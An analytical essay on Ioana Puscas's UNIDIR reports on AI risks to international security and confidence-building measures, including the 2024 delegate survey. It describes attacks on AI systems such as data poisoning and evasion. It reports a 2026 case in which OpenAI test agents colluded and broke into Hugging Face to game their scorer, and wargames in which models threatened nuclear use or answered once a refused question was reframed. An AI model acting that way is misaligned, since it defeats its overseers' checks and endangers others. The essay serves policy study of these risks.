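# Ioana Puscas's UNIDIR report on AI risks to international security and confidence-building measures

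## What the report is and what confidence-building measures are

In October 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *AI and International Security*, a report by Ioana Puscas on how artificial intelligence could endanger peace between states. Puscas sorts the risks into six kinds, three arising from the technology and the people who operate it and three from its effects on global security. She wrote the report to prepare for confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are voluntary steps that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended conflict, such as sharing information or giving notice of a military exercise. Puscas writes in the summary that the report offers no options for CBMs at this stage and doesn't prioritize any of the risks, because it is for states and other parties concerned to shape the CBMs.

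UNIDIR does research and convenes discussions but does not negotiate treaties. The UN General Assembly set it up in 1980, following a French initiative in 1978, and its funding comes mainly from voluntary contributions by member states, according to a background note by UNIDIR (2020). It is autonomous within the UN and based in Geneva. Five European governments and Microsoft funded the programme that produced the 2023 report. According to a notice at the front, the author alone is responsible for the views in the report, so they are not a UN position. Puscas was then a researcher on AI in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. She is now a senior researcher there. Her previous post, according to UNIDIR's profile page *Ioana Puscas*, was senior research officer at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where she also worked on emerging technologies.

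The report is the second of three publications. Puscas announced a two-phase project in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Framing Paper* (December 2022). The first phase would map the risks, and the second would explore possible measures with states and others. The 2023 report completed the first phase, and UNIDIR also issued a short version of it, Puscas's *AI Risks Taxonomy* (2023). For the second phase, UNIDIR held a closed workshop in late May 2024 with delegates from every UN regional group and surveyed states on a list of suggested measures. The list and the survey results appeared that July in the final report, Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*. The 2023 report ends instead with open questions about which forum states should use, who should take part, and whether the measures need some means of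 verification, though its subtitle, which includes the phrase "Paving the Path for Confidence-Building Measures", can easily lead readers to credit it with the list.

### Confidence-building measures in the Cold War

The UN's disarmament office defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", avert escalation, lower military tension and build trust between countries. A state can adopt them alone or agree on them with one or more other states. Governments used such measures for centuries without naming them. The term, and most of the examples people still base their arguments on, come from the Cold War.

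The agreement to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow was the first of this sort between the two powers. The historical note printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) traces the idea through several years of disarmament talks. In July 1962 the Soviet Union added better communication between heads of government to its draft treaty on general and complete disarmament, but would not separate it from the rest of the programme. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the two governments came close to nuclear war and had no quick way of reaching each other. In December the United States argued that states could adopt small measures against accidental war one at a time, without waiting for disarmament. The two sides signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963.

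Washington and Moscow built a telegraph line with teleprinters at both ends, a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English. Each government promised to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to send any. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, described the link as a "limited but practical step", which seems about right. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to head off a misunderstanding about the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. The line was used again during the war of 1973.

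The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more everyday danger, the aggressive manoeuvring of American and Soviet ships and aircraft near each other at sea. Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. William Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says the negotiation took two sessions of nine days each, and credits the speed to the naval staffs, who kept the talks practical and away from political attention. Under the agreement, the two navies announce their operations and intentions by recognised signals, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). The agreement also restricts some military activities in international waters and provides for notice of naval exercises.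 The two sides meet annually to review compliance. Eleven other NATO members later had similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

The annual meeting proved useful even when relations were very poor. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the naval historian David Winkler (2022) describes the review of May 1980, held five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. In April, while the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, the United States counted six Soviet violations of the agreement in eight days, and two more incidents followed later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that Moscow might call a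 postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed so that each side could complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings of earlier years. The Soviet officers were rather hurt and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews continued through the early 1980s. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers that approached US exercises. Lehman's own service ran the arrangement, and Winkler gives no count of incidents before and after 1972 to check his account against. Still, Lehman served an administration with little wish to flatter Moscow, and he described concessions on both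 sides.

Europe took up the idea on a larger scale in 1975. In the Helsinki Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, 35 states from both blocs agreed to exchange military information, notify one another of major military activities and, on a voluntary basis, allow them to be observed. The Final Act introduced the term CBM into diplomatic language. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added provisions for verification and tied limits on the number of troops in military activities to a duty of prior notice. The Vienna Document of 1990 covered short-term procedures for reducing risk as well as longer-term routines, including on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information. States have revised it since, and the 1999 version limits how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks may take place within three years.

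"Voluntary" describes some of these measures only loosely. The hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea agreement were formal agreements between governments, and both took effect the day they were signed. Puscas, like most writers, counts them as CBMs, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear for what a purely voluntary declaration about AI could achieve.

Rival governments can want confidence-building measures to work even if they trust each other in nothing else. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted a war that began with a misread manoeuvre, and sending a signal or a telegram took little effort and didn't require giving up any weapons. Puscas argues in the framing paper that the measures' lack of legal force has at times encouraged states to join and comply, though it also makes the measures harder to implement and verify. Long practice also puts some pressure on states to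 comply. UNIDIR specialists in other fields of disarmament, whose views Puscas collected for the 2024 report, observed that states come to expect compliance even with voluntary practices, and react sternly when a state abruptly drops one it has followed for decades, such as reporting on its nuclear activities.

These measures do not settle the underlying dispute. The Soviet army stayed in Afghanistan throughout the cordial naval reviews. CBMs can also fail at their limited purpose, and the framing paper lists selective implementation, deception and policy changes after shifts in domestic politics among the common failures. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, is a discouraging example. Its members are supposed to file regular forms on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes, but many do not. Some lack trained staff, though the specialists thought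 unwillingness was the bigger and more persistent obstacle. A form that an overworked ministry fills in wrongly can also look like concealment and reduce trust.

### How Puscas made the risk taxonomy

If CBMs work by removing particular misunderstandings, someone has to identify the ones AI is likely to cause. Puscas set out to do this in the 2023 report. She reviewed existing technical and strategic literature and interviewed seven experts, among them Dan Hendrycks, Helen Toner and Andrew Lohn (one of the seven is anonymous). She ran no experiments and assembled no new dataset. Four outside reviewers read the report. It has no methods section to explain how she chose the experts or searched the literature.

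Puscas's interviewees and reviewers came from a fairly small circle. She interviewed Lohn and Toner and also cites their papers. Lohn and one of the reviewers, Benjamin Boudreaux, had co-written an earlier study of military AI whose classification of risks she set out to improve on. Such overlap is fairly common in a young field and probably helped with accuracy, but it means the reviewers already had ties to the literature the report covers. Occasionally a claim also rests only on an interview. For example, Puscas quotes Hendrycks's figure that 98% of researchers work on making AI more capable rather than safer, and her only reference for it is her interview with him.

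Puscas defines risk more narrowly than is usual. She quotes the International Organization for Standardization, which defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. She asks instead how AI may make armed conflict more likely or otherwise harm international security. It could do so through accidents and escalation, through effects that states struggle to contain (such as those of certain weapons), or by generally worsening relations between states. The definition suits a project on CBMs, but it does not require anyone to estimate a probability, and the taxonomy does not show which of the six kinds of risk deserves attention first.

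Puscas made a new classification because specialists had studied the risks separately. Computer security researchers, for example, looked at attacks on AI systems, while others looked at what happens when AI meets biotechnology. Diplomats had picked up terms such as bias and unpredictability, but had no account of how one problem leads to another. The need for one became more pressing when the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023. A specialist in one risk could miss the danger of several occurring in sequence. For example, a system may fail in unfamiliar surroundings, its operator may trust it too much to notice, and a neighbouring state may mistake the result for an attack.

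Puscas describes two other ways of classifying the risks. In 2020 Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, divided the risks of military AI into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic ones, from the standpoint of the United States. In August 2023 two British research centres, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, sorted risks by the stage of an AI system's life where they may occur, from design and training through use to long-term spread. The British scheme helps regulators decide when to intervene. RAND's has a separate category for law and ethics, which Puscas's lacks. Hers separates what can go wrong with an AI system from what can then go wrong between states, which is more useful for negotiators. But her categories overlap, since a single drone accident can be both a technological failure and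 a cause of escalation. Puscas accepts this and insists throughout that the risks reinforce one another.

The project's scope also widened between the first publication and the second. In the framing paper, Puscas limited it to military uses of AI and presented this as the gap UNIDIR would fill, since more work already existed on civilian safety. The 2023 report covers AI and international security generally, and the 2024 report states that the scope is not limited to military uses or to any class of weapon. There was good reason to widen it, because a chemistry program written to find medicines can also suggest poisons, and a faked video can inflame a crisis even if no army made it. But the wider scope takes the project further from the Cold War measures it draws on, which dealt with ships, troops and tanks. These belong to governments, and the other side can usually see and count them.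 AI software is easy to copy, and much of it belongs to companies. Puscas concludes that measures for so general a technology may need new approaches, and that lessons even from cybersecurity, the nearest precedent, may not carry over entirely.

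## How the report traces AI failures and uses to international conflict

Puscas sorts the six kinds of risk into two clusters. The first covers how an AI system can go wrong, whether on its own (safety), because someone attacks it (cybersecurity), or because people misread or misuse it (human–machine interaction). The second covers how AI can harm relations between states by leading them into bad decisions (miscalculation), making a conflict larger or more intense (escalation), or spreading weapons (proliferation). Much of her argument is about how failures in the first cluster lead to harm in the second. But AI can also harm relations between states without failing, for example when a government is alarmed by a rival's investment in it.

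### How AI systems fail

A brittle AI system works well within certain conditions and fails outside them. Puscas gives the example of a program trained on thousands of pictures of ships, which may still miss a ship when the weather changes. Even a well-built system can fail this way, and because it may do very well in tests, its users have little reason to expect the failure. In one of her scenarios, a surveillance drone patrols a disputed border over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages. Its vision system fails, it strays into the neighbouring country's airspace, and the neighbour mistakes the flight for a provocation or an attack.

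A specification problem is a gap between what designers want a system to do and what they have told or rewarded it to do. Engineers often train a system by giving it points for good results. If they reward it for detecting military trucks, it may learn to circle a small area and detect the same truck repeatedly, which researchers call reward hacking. A system can also learn from a coincidence. A ground vehicle that keeps encountering trees near warehouses may come to rely on the connection, though the two are unrelated. Engineers catch many such faults in training, but Puscas thinks it unrealistic to expect them to catch every one, especially as the technology becomes more complex.

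Attackers can steal a model's secrets, corrupt its behaviour or slow it down, which security specialists call attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker can steal a model by sending it many inputs and recording enough answers to build a close copy, and what they learn can help them manipulate the original later. Attacks on integrity have had the most attention from policymakers. The attacker may tamper with the training data so that the system learns to make errors (data poisoning), or alter the inputs to the trained system (evasion). Anish Athalye and colleagues 3-D printed a turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues made changes to a picture of a stop sign that people could not see, and a neural network classified it as a yield sign. Attacks on availability use inputs that need so much energy and computation that the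 system slows or stops, which matters most when it has to react immediately.

Puscas thinks the attacker generally has the advantage. She cites Andrew Lohn's finding that an afternoon was enough to build several versions of an evasion attack, each in fewer than 20 lines of code. Engineers can retrain a system on examples of one attack, but the system may then cope less well with others. If many drones run the same software, someone who can take over one may be able to take over all of them. But she notes that poisoning can require a great deal of data, and that an outsider may need many attempts to guess how a system works.

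Even a system that works as intended can do harm if its operators trust it too much or too little. Automation bias, the habit of relying too heavily on a machine's output, can lead operators to miss a problem because the machine does not alert them to it, or to follow a wrong recommendation without questioning it. A long run of good performance makes both errors more likely, because people stop paying close attention.

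Puscas's real case is from 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18 in two incidents, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing, and they lacked proper training for so complex a system. They trusted the machine, and later investigations did not find them negligent. There was a human in the loop, but one who could do little. John Hawley, who studied the Patriot, concluded that such a weapon is "a de facto fully automated system" in the hands of a poorly trained crew.

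Puscas attributes the shootings to a combination of causes but says that system failure was not one of them. This seems to understate the system's role. By her own account, operational training had already shown that the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar), and nobody had corrected the problem or added it to the training protocols. The case supports her point about operators well, but it also shows how hard it is to separate a safety failure from a failure of human–machine interaction. It is weaker evidence about conflict between states, since the victims were allies and the shootings started no new hostilities.

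### What AI can do to relations between states

A government miscalculates when it acts on a wrong reading of an adversary or a situation. AI can cause such misreadings at any level, from an officer choosing a target to a cabinet deciding whether to use force. In many countries, intelligence from public sources makes up an estimated 80 to 90% of all intelligence activity, and analysts use AI at scale to sift it. Language models can summarise long texts or draft intelligence reports. Forecasting tools try to predict violence, and battle management software combines intelligence with suggested courses of action. Palantir, an American software company, demonstrated such software with built-in language models in April 2023. Puscas worries that a polished display can make a poor assessment look reliable, and that people under stress may be more inclined to trust it. These tools can influence the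 decision to use force in the first place, even though they seem less dangerous than autonomous weapons. Governments may also misjudge one another's AI, and a state that overestimates its rival's capabilities may rush its own weapons into service.

Escalation can be intentional, accidental (as when someone misuses a weapon), or inadvertent, when a state deliberately does something it considers harmless and the other side disagrees. Puscas's main worry here is speed. If autonomous weapons fight each other faster than people can follow, leaders may lose the chance to stop. She points out that leaders in past crises have more often than not looked for a way out, and that accidental wars have been fairly rare, but a system that responds automatically leaves no time for second thoughts. In another of her scenarios, an air defence system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack.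 It has eight seconds to respond, and starts launching interceptors. Other states' early-warning systems detect the launch, and those states may order a counter-attack.

Puscas expects nuclear states to be slow to put AI into nuclear command and control, because they consider it too vulnerable and unpredictable. They are more likely to use it for early warning, where it could spot unusual movements of troops or equipment. But it could also misread those movements and cause a state to raise its alert level. AI can increase nuclear danger even without being connected to a nuclear weapon. If better sensors and drones make one country's conventional forces a greater threat to another's nuclear arsenal, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate. It may then adopt a doctrine that allows limited nuclear use against a stronger conventional opponent.

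Disinformation adds to these pressures. During a crisis, faked video or audio can make leaders fear a pre-emptive attack. It can also enter the public material that intelligence analysts collect and mislead a government it was not aimed at.

Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or of the means to make them, to more states or groups. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that software for discovering medicines can also design toxic molecules. AI may also make difficult laboratory knowledge easier to understand. It is less clear how close this brings anyone to a weapon, and Puscas describes this differently in her two 2023 texts. In the full report she says the barriers to producing a molecule designed on a computer are small, since many companies sell chemical synthesis. In the short version she cautions that a computational result "may not be very easily translated into physical weapons".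 The statements are compatible, because a molecule must still be turned into a weapon after it is produced, but someone who reads only the full report could be more alarmed than the evidence warrants.

Language models may also help people write malicious code. Developers train them to refuse, but Puscas thinks the risk remains, especially as openly available models spread. AI software spreads easily because people can adapt it for new purposes at little cost. Autonomous weapons can engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They may spread as uncrewed aircraft become cheap and simple autonomy becomes easy to add. AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find a target. The project found that manufacturers keep adding autonomous functions.

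### From a false label to a wider war

Puscas's fullest scenario involves four of the six risks. A military sends an armed drone to find and attack a fleet of vehicles carrying soldiers and weapons. The drone recognises vehicles with a model trained on examples labelled "enemy" or "non-enemy". A third party has gained access to the model and subtly changed the labels, so that it classifies civilian buses as military vehicles. In a footnote she describes the attack as an alteration of the system's inputs, but by her own definitions it is data poisoning. The difference matters to a defender because false labels take effect only when the model is trained or retrained on them, so the fault may be in place long before the mission.

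The operators see nothing wrong, because the drone's alerts reach their remote command post with a high confidence score. The score reflects how well the picture fits what the model has learned, so a model that has learned the wrong thing can give a high score to a mistaken identification. The operators are far from the scene and events are moving fast, so they approve the strike, and the drone hits the buses. A cyberattack has led to automation bias and then to a miscalculation.

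The other side sees an attack on civilians and may retaliate, and the fighting may spread beyond the original targets and aims. Puscas adds that the possible presence of a saboteur fuels mistrust and makes it harder to end hostilities. A government that blames the strike on tampering has to convince an enemy that has good reason to doubt it, and may not itself know who was responsible.

In a variant, a rogue actor who cannot break into the software paints military insignia on the buses instead. This time the operators realise someone has deceived the system, so they hold their fire and switch off the recognition software. Nobody on the buses dies, but the operators now trust the system less and need more time to find the real target.

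Every step of the main scenario is plausible, but we can't infer much from that about how likely the whole sequence is. Suppose, for illustration, that it has four steps: successful tampering, an error that nobody notices, an approved strike and a wider conflict. If each step had a one-in-ten chance of following the one before it, one tampering attempt in 10,000 would lead to a wider conflict. But a crisis may make the later steps more likely, because it hurries the operators and may make the enemy assume the worst. If tampering still succeeded one time in ten but each later step had an even chance, the figure would be one in 80. Puscas gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

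### What diplomats can do with an unranked list

In her conclusion, Puscas concedes that some of the worst cases have not happened and remain partly speculative. The report does not rank the risks it lists, which include both a drone that strays across a border and an autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon. The lack of a ranking is a drawback for a foreign ministry with a small staff.

Still, ranking the risks would have required evidence that hardly existed in 2023, and states would probably have argued over the order. They agree more readily on what can go wrong. In March 2023, several states sent papers to the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The State of Palestine warned of faulty sensors and hacking. Russia listed loss of control through technical failure or hacking, and wrong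 decisions by the system or its operator. Puscas quotes both and notes that states acknowledge these risks even when they differ on how to deal with them.

A shared list of mechanisms also helps governments look for where a chain of events is easiest to interrupt. In the bus scenario, a government can do little about its enemy's anger after the strike, but it can give its own operators time to look at the picture. For this purpose, the list's accuracy matters more than its order, and later events have begun to test that accuracy.

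### Evidence since 2023

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, AI-enabled targeting and intelligence software that helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed, nobody had properly updated the military's record of it, and the targeting process did not catch the error. The unpublished review reportedly also mentions cuts to the staff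 who work on preventing civilian harm (*Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, IBTimes UK, 2026), though that article's headline goes further than the findings it describes.

The role of AI remains unresolved. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. Both could be true, because the software may have processed an old record as designed and a person may have approved the result too quickly.

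If the press reports are right, Minab fits Puscas's account of over-trust and miscalculation much better than her account of hacking or brittleness. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, a problem similar to that of the Patriot crews, who had ten seconds. But militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, said that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. Because the strike took place in a war that had already begun, it is evidence of how AI may make a war worse but offers little evidence on whether AI could start one.

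Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, and the results bear on how such models might advise a government. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), every model made nuclear threats. Tactical nuclear use was less common, and full strategic nuclear war was rare. In two games GPT-5.2 chose a step short of full nuclear war, but a random element in the simulation turned both into full nuclear war, much like accidental escalation. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. When models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. Puscas had repeated a suggestion by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre that AI systems could be "perfect strategic agents", free of loss aversion and other human biases. These models seem to have had a bias of their own, which supports her broader fear that machines will not look for a way out as human leaders have tended to.

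The models' caution also depended on how researchers put the question. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game between two fictional nations. This weakness is harder to find by testing than a failure to recognise a ship in bad weather, because no test can cover every way of wording a question. Games are limited evidence, since officers in a real headquarters could question a model's advice, though they might not if they behaved like the Patriot crews.

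The incident that fits the taxonomy least well took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

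The term "specification problem" covers part of this. The agents pursued a passing score while OpenAI wanted honest attempts, which is reward hacking in Puscas's sense. But nothing in her example suggests that the system circling a single truck recognises that its designers wanted something else. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did recognise that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was maximising its own score. One could stretch the term to include training that rewarded the wrong habits, but the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

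The report's other categories don't cover the Hugging Face attack either. Puscas describes safety failures as unintended malfunctions and cybersecurity risks as attacks on AI systems, and under proliferation she considers people who use AI to attack others. At Hugging Face, the AI agents attacked without any person telling them to, and they were dangerous because they were competent. If such agents broke into a foreign government's network, that government would have to decide whether it faced a malfunction or a hostile act, as it would with the stray drone. It would have less reason to believe the break-in was an accident, because the agents would have acted deliberately even if no state intended the attack.

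## The measures suggested in 2024 and how states rated them

A government that finds another country's drone in its airspace, or another country's AI agents in its network, needs to know quickly whether the intrusion was deliberate. CBMs can make that information easier to get and to believe. In 2023 Puscas left open the questions of forum, participants and verification. In her 2024 report she adds a more basic question, "Build confidence about what exactly?", and practical ones about how states would begin and what resources they would need to commit. She doesn't settle these questions, but she lists possible measures for states to debate and reports how some states reacted to them.

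### Transparency, cooperation and constraint

Puscas sorts CBMs by what states do under them. Under transparency measures, states share information. In 2013, for example, a UN expert group on outer space recommended that states announce planned launches and any manoeuvre that could endanger other spacecraft. Under cooperation measures, states work together. In cybersecurity, a UN working group encourages governments to name diplomatic and technical contacts for a global directory and to practise using it in exercises. Under constraint measures, states limit their own activities. Besides its three-year limit on the largest exercises, the Vienna Document of 1999 limits how many exercises with more than 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks states may hold in a single year.

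These types overlap, since a promise to announce troop movements is also a promise not to make unannounced ones. Puscas calls a measure a constraint only if it was originally worded as a restraint. By this definition, constraints are rare in global agreements. Rivals have accepted them more often in bilateral or regional agreements, and the only example in her table is the Vienna Document.

### The ten measures

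Puscas presents her list as "food for thought" and adds that it does not necessarily reflect a UNIDIR position. Each of the ten measures comes with one or two ways to carry it out, sixteen in all:

1. States without a national AI strategy publicly commit to writing one, or states share advice on how to write them.
2. National experts discuss common terms and standards for AI safety, or states create a new international forum on the subject.
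3. States publish how they review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, or pay to train the reviewers.
4. Militaries hold regular talks on situations that may escalate, or on the risks of using AI for purposes other than weapons.
5. States support civilian research on AI safety at home, or encourage unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics of different countries (Track II exchanges).
6. States agree on limits for particular high-risk uses of AI, for example in a joint declaration that is politically but not legally binding.
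7. States adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, with red lines for their use.
8. States publish good practices and lessons from testing AI.
9. States extend their own controls against proliferation to cover AI, or bring experts together to raise AI risks in other disarmament bodies.
10. The UN creates a group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI.

Puscas deliberately mixed large diplomatic projects with measures a government could carry out on its own. Nearly all the measures involve publishing something, meeting or paying for something. Only the limits on high-risk uses and the code of conduct clearly involve a state giving up an option.

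### How delegates scored the list

At UNIDIR's workshop in May 2024, delegates scored the measures and discussed them. Puscas names no speaker or country, because the workshop's rules forbade it. On the choice of forum, some pointed out that CBMs for cybersecurity had worked well regionally, while others worried that small groups would settle on local standards that would later be "impossible" to spread. Delegates generally saw regional and global talks as complementary. Some wanted to involve industry, and several wanted training for states that do not develop AI, so that those states could take part. When someone objected that AI has no clear definition, others replied that states had developed CBMs for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is. Puscas hardly mentions verification in her summary.

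Delegates then scored every option twice, once for acceptability (whether it was politically acceptable and feasible) and once for impact (how much good they expected it to do). A score of 1 meant none and 4 meant high. The averages for five of the options were as follows:

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to writing national AI strategies | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Hold military-to-military talks on situations that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
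| Agree on politically binding limits on high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates most readily accepted writing a national strategy, which a government can do alone. This is politically easy, as Puscas notes, and many states still lack a strategy. Delegates expected limits on high-risk uses to do the most good but found them slightly harder to accept, perhaps because declaring limits commits a government to them. Talks between militaries rated well for both benefit and acceptability, and they only commit states to attending.

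Proposals for new bodies received the lowest ratings. Puscas suggests that states may fear duplicating existing work and that small delegations may lack the staff for another process. Some participants wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Participants objected less to the subject itself, since Track II exchanges on AI safety scored 3.5 for acceptability. Delegates were more willing to support training for legal reviews (3.3) than to publish their own procedures (3.0).

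Puscas seems to overstate the result when she sees a "strong preference for addressing high-risk areas" in the scores. Five options scored higher for acceptability than the talks on escalation, and only one of these, raising AI risks in other disarmament bodies, clearly concerns a high-risk area. A more cautious reading is that delegates liked talking and publishing, were a little warier of commitments, and did not want new institutions. They also did not generally expect the more acceptable options to do more good. Leaving out the UN expert group, which ranked last for both acceptability and expected benefit, the correlation between the average scores for the two is only about 0.1.

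The survey cannot show what governments in general would accept. UNIDIR selected the participants, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have given different results. She does not give the number of respondents, which matters because the averages are close together, with 14 of the 16 options scoring at least 3 for acceptability. If 20 delegates took part, one who changed a rating from 2 to 4 would move that option's average by 0.1. Readers also can't tell whether the countries with the most advanced military AI rated the measures like the rest, though measures to prevent war between major powers are of little use without those powers' support.

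### Which of the six risks the measures address

Puscas suggests that states ask which measures would address which risks, but she does not match them herself. Others could reasonably match them differently from the way this report does.

The list mostly addresses safety failures. Common standards, published testing practices and civilian research could all help engineers find brittle systems before anyone deploys them. The list addresses attacks on AI systems less fully, since it includes cybersecurity research but no channel for warning other states about newly discovered weaknesses. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the Helsinki conference, already encourages its members to report vulnerabilities in ordinary computer systems.

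The options cover human–machine interaction least. None mentions operators' training, their displays or the time they have to overrule a machine, though these were the problems in the Patriot shootdowns and perhaps at Minab. Militaries could still raise these issues in their talks on their own initiative.

National strategies may reduce miscalculation a little by showing what a government intends. But they consist mainly of general principles, and a neighbour could not use them to predict what a particular drone will do, so talks on doctrine would probably help more. Such talks, the code of conduct and the limits on high-risk uses are also the main measures against escalation, and they help mostly before a crisis starts. The list has no crisis hotline and no advance notice of exercises or deployments that involve autonomous systems. When a drone strays across a border, the neighbour needs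 an explanation within minutes, and an annual meeting can help only if it has already set up a contact to call. The omission is odd because Puscas's own typology includes both points of contact and notifications. Delegates could not score these measures for AI, so the survey gives no evidence on whether states would accept them.

A hotline would not help in the scenario where the air defence system has eight seconds to respond, because nobody would have time to call. Only an earlier agreement to limit automatic launches could prevent the mistake.

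The listed measures against proliferation are stronger domestic controls and work with other disarmament bodies. Both are sensible, but they rely on governments, while companies own many of the models that might help someone design a toxin or write malicious code.

### What other authors propose

Other authors had already suggested ways to fill some of these gaps. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021) proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" similar to the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. States would agree on how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near one another. They could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. The main advantage is that other countries can see how a drone behaves, but not its programming. A state could also act alone, for example by announcing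 that its autonomous ships will never fire first.

Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that such rules fail when a state gains too much by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for attacking ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. They also consider marking autonomous systems to show their degree of autonomy, and banning them from certain areas. But a state could use false markings, and states often dispute who owns the areas where a ban would help most. For nuclear weapons, they discuss an agreement that humans must control every launch decision. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might refuse, because it wants automatic retaliation as a deterrent.

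In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025), who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, prefers to adapt existing measures. He expects states to refuse to let rivals inspect their software or learn its faults, and points out that even a willing state would struggle to prove that its software works as intended. He therefore concentrates on hardware and plans. States could include AI in the information on defence budgets and doctrine that they exchange under the Vienna Document, demonstrate new AI-equipped vehicles without disclosing code, and use existing contact points to explain accidents. He suggests that states take these steps voluntarily, because Russia's war against Ukraine makes it unlikely that they will amend the document soon.

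Miotto argues that a neighbouring state that sees a new surveillance drone at the border may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. This is plausible while the drone stays on its own side, but if it crosses the border, the neighbour will want to know whether the software failed. A contact point can answer that quickly, but the neighbour still has to take the answer on trust.

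Companies have a larger role in the proposals from a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommends hotlines, incident sharing and crisis simulations. It also recommends measures that are more technical, such as system cards (documents that set out a model's capabilities and limits), watermarks for AI-generated content, joint testing for dangerous behaviour, and shared datasets for safety tests. AI companies could adopt several of these without waiting for governments. Commercial space operators set a precedent when, according to Puscas, they began to define their own best practices after talks between governments stalled.

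Watermarks could help with faked video in a crisis, a problem that nothing on Puscas's list directly addresses, but Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove some watermarks just by compressing an image. Outsiders often can't check a system card, because it may describe a version of the model that the company has not released. Hotlines work only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary. Many of the workshop's authors worked for AI companies, which gave them technical knowledge, but their employers may well prefer voluntary measures to regulation.

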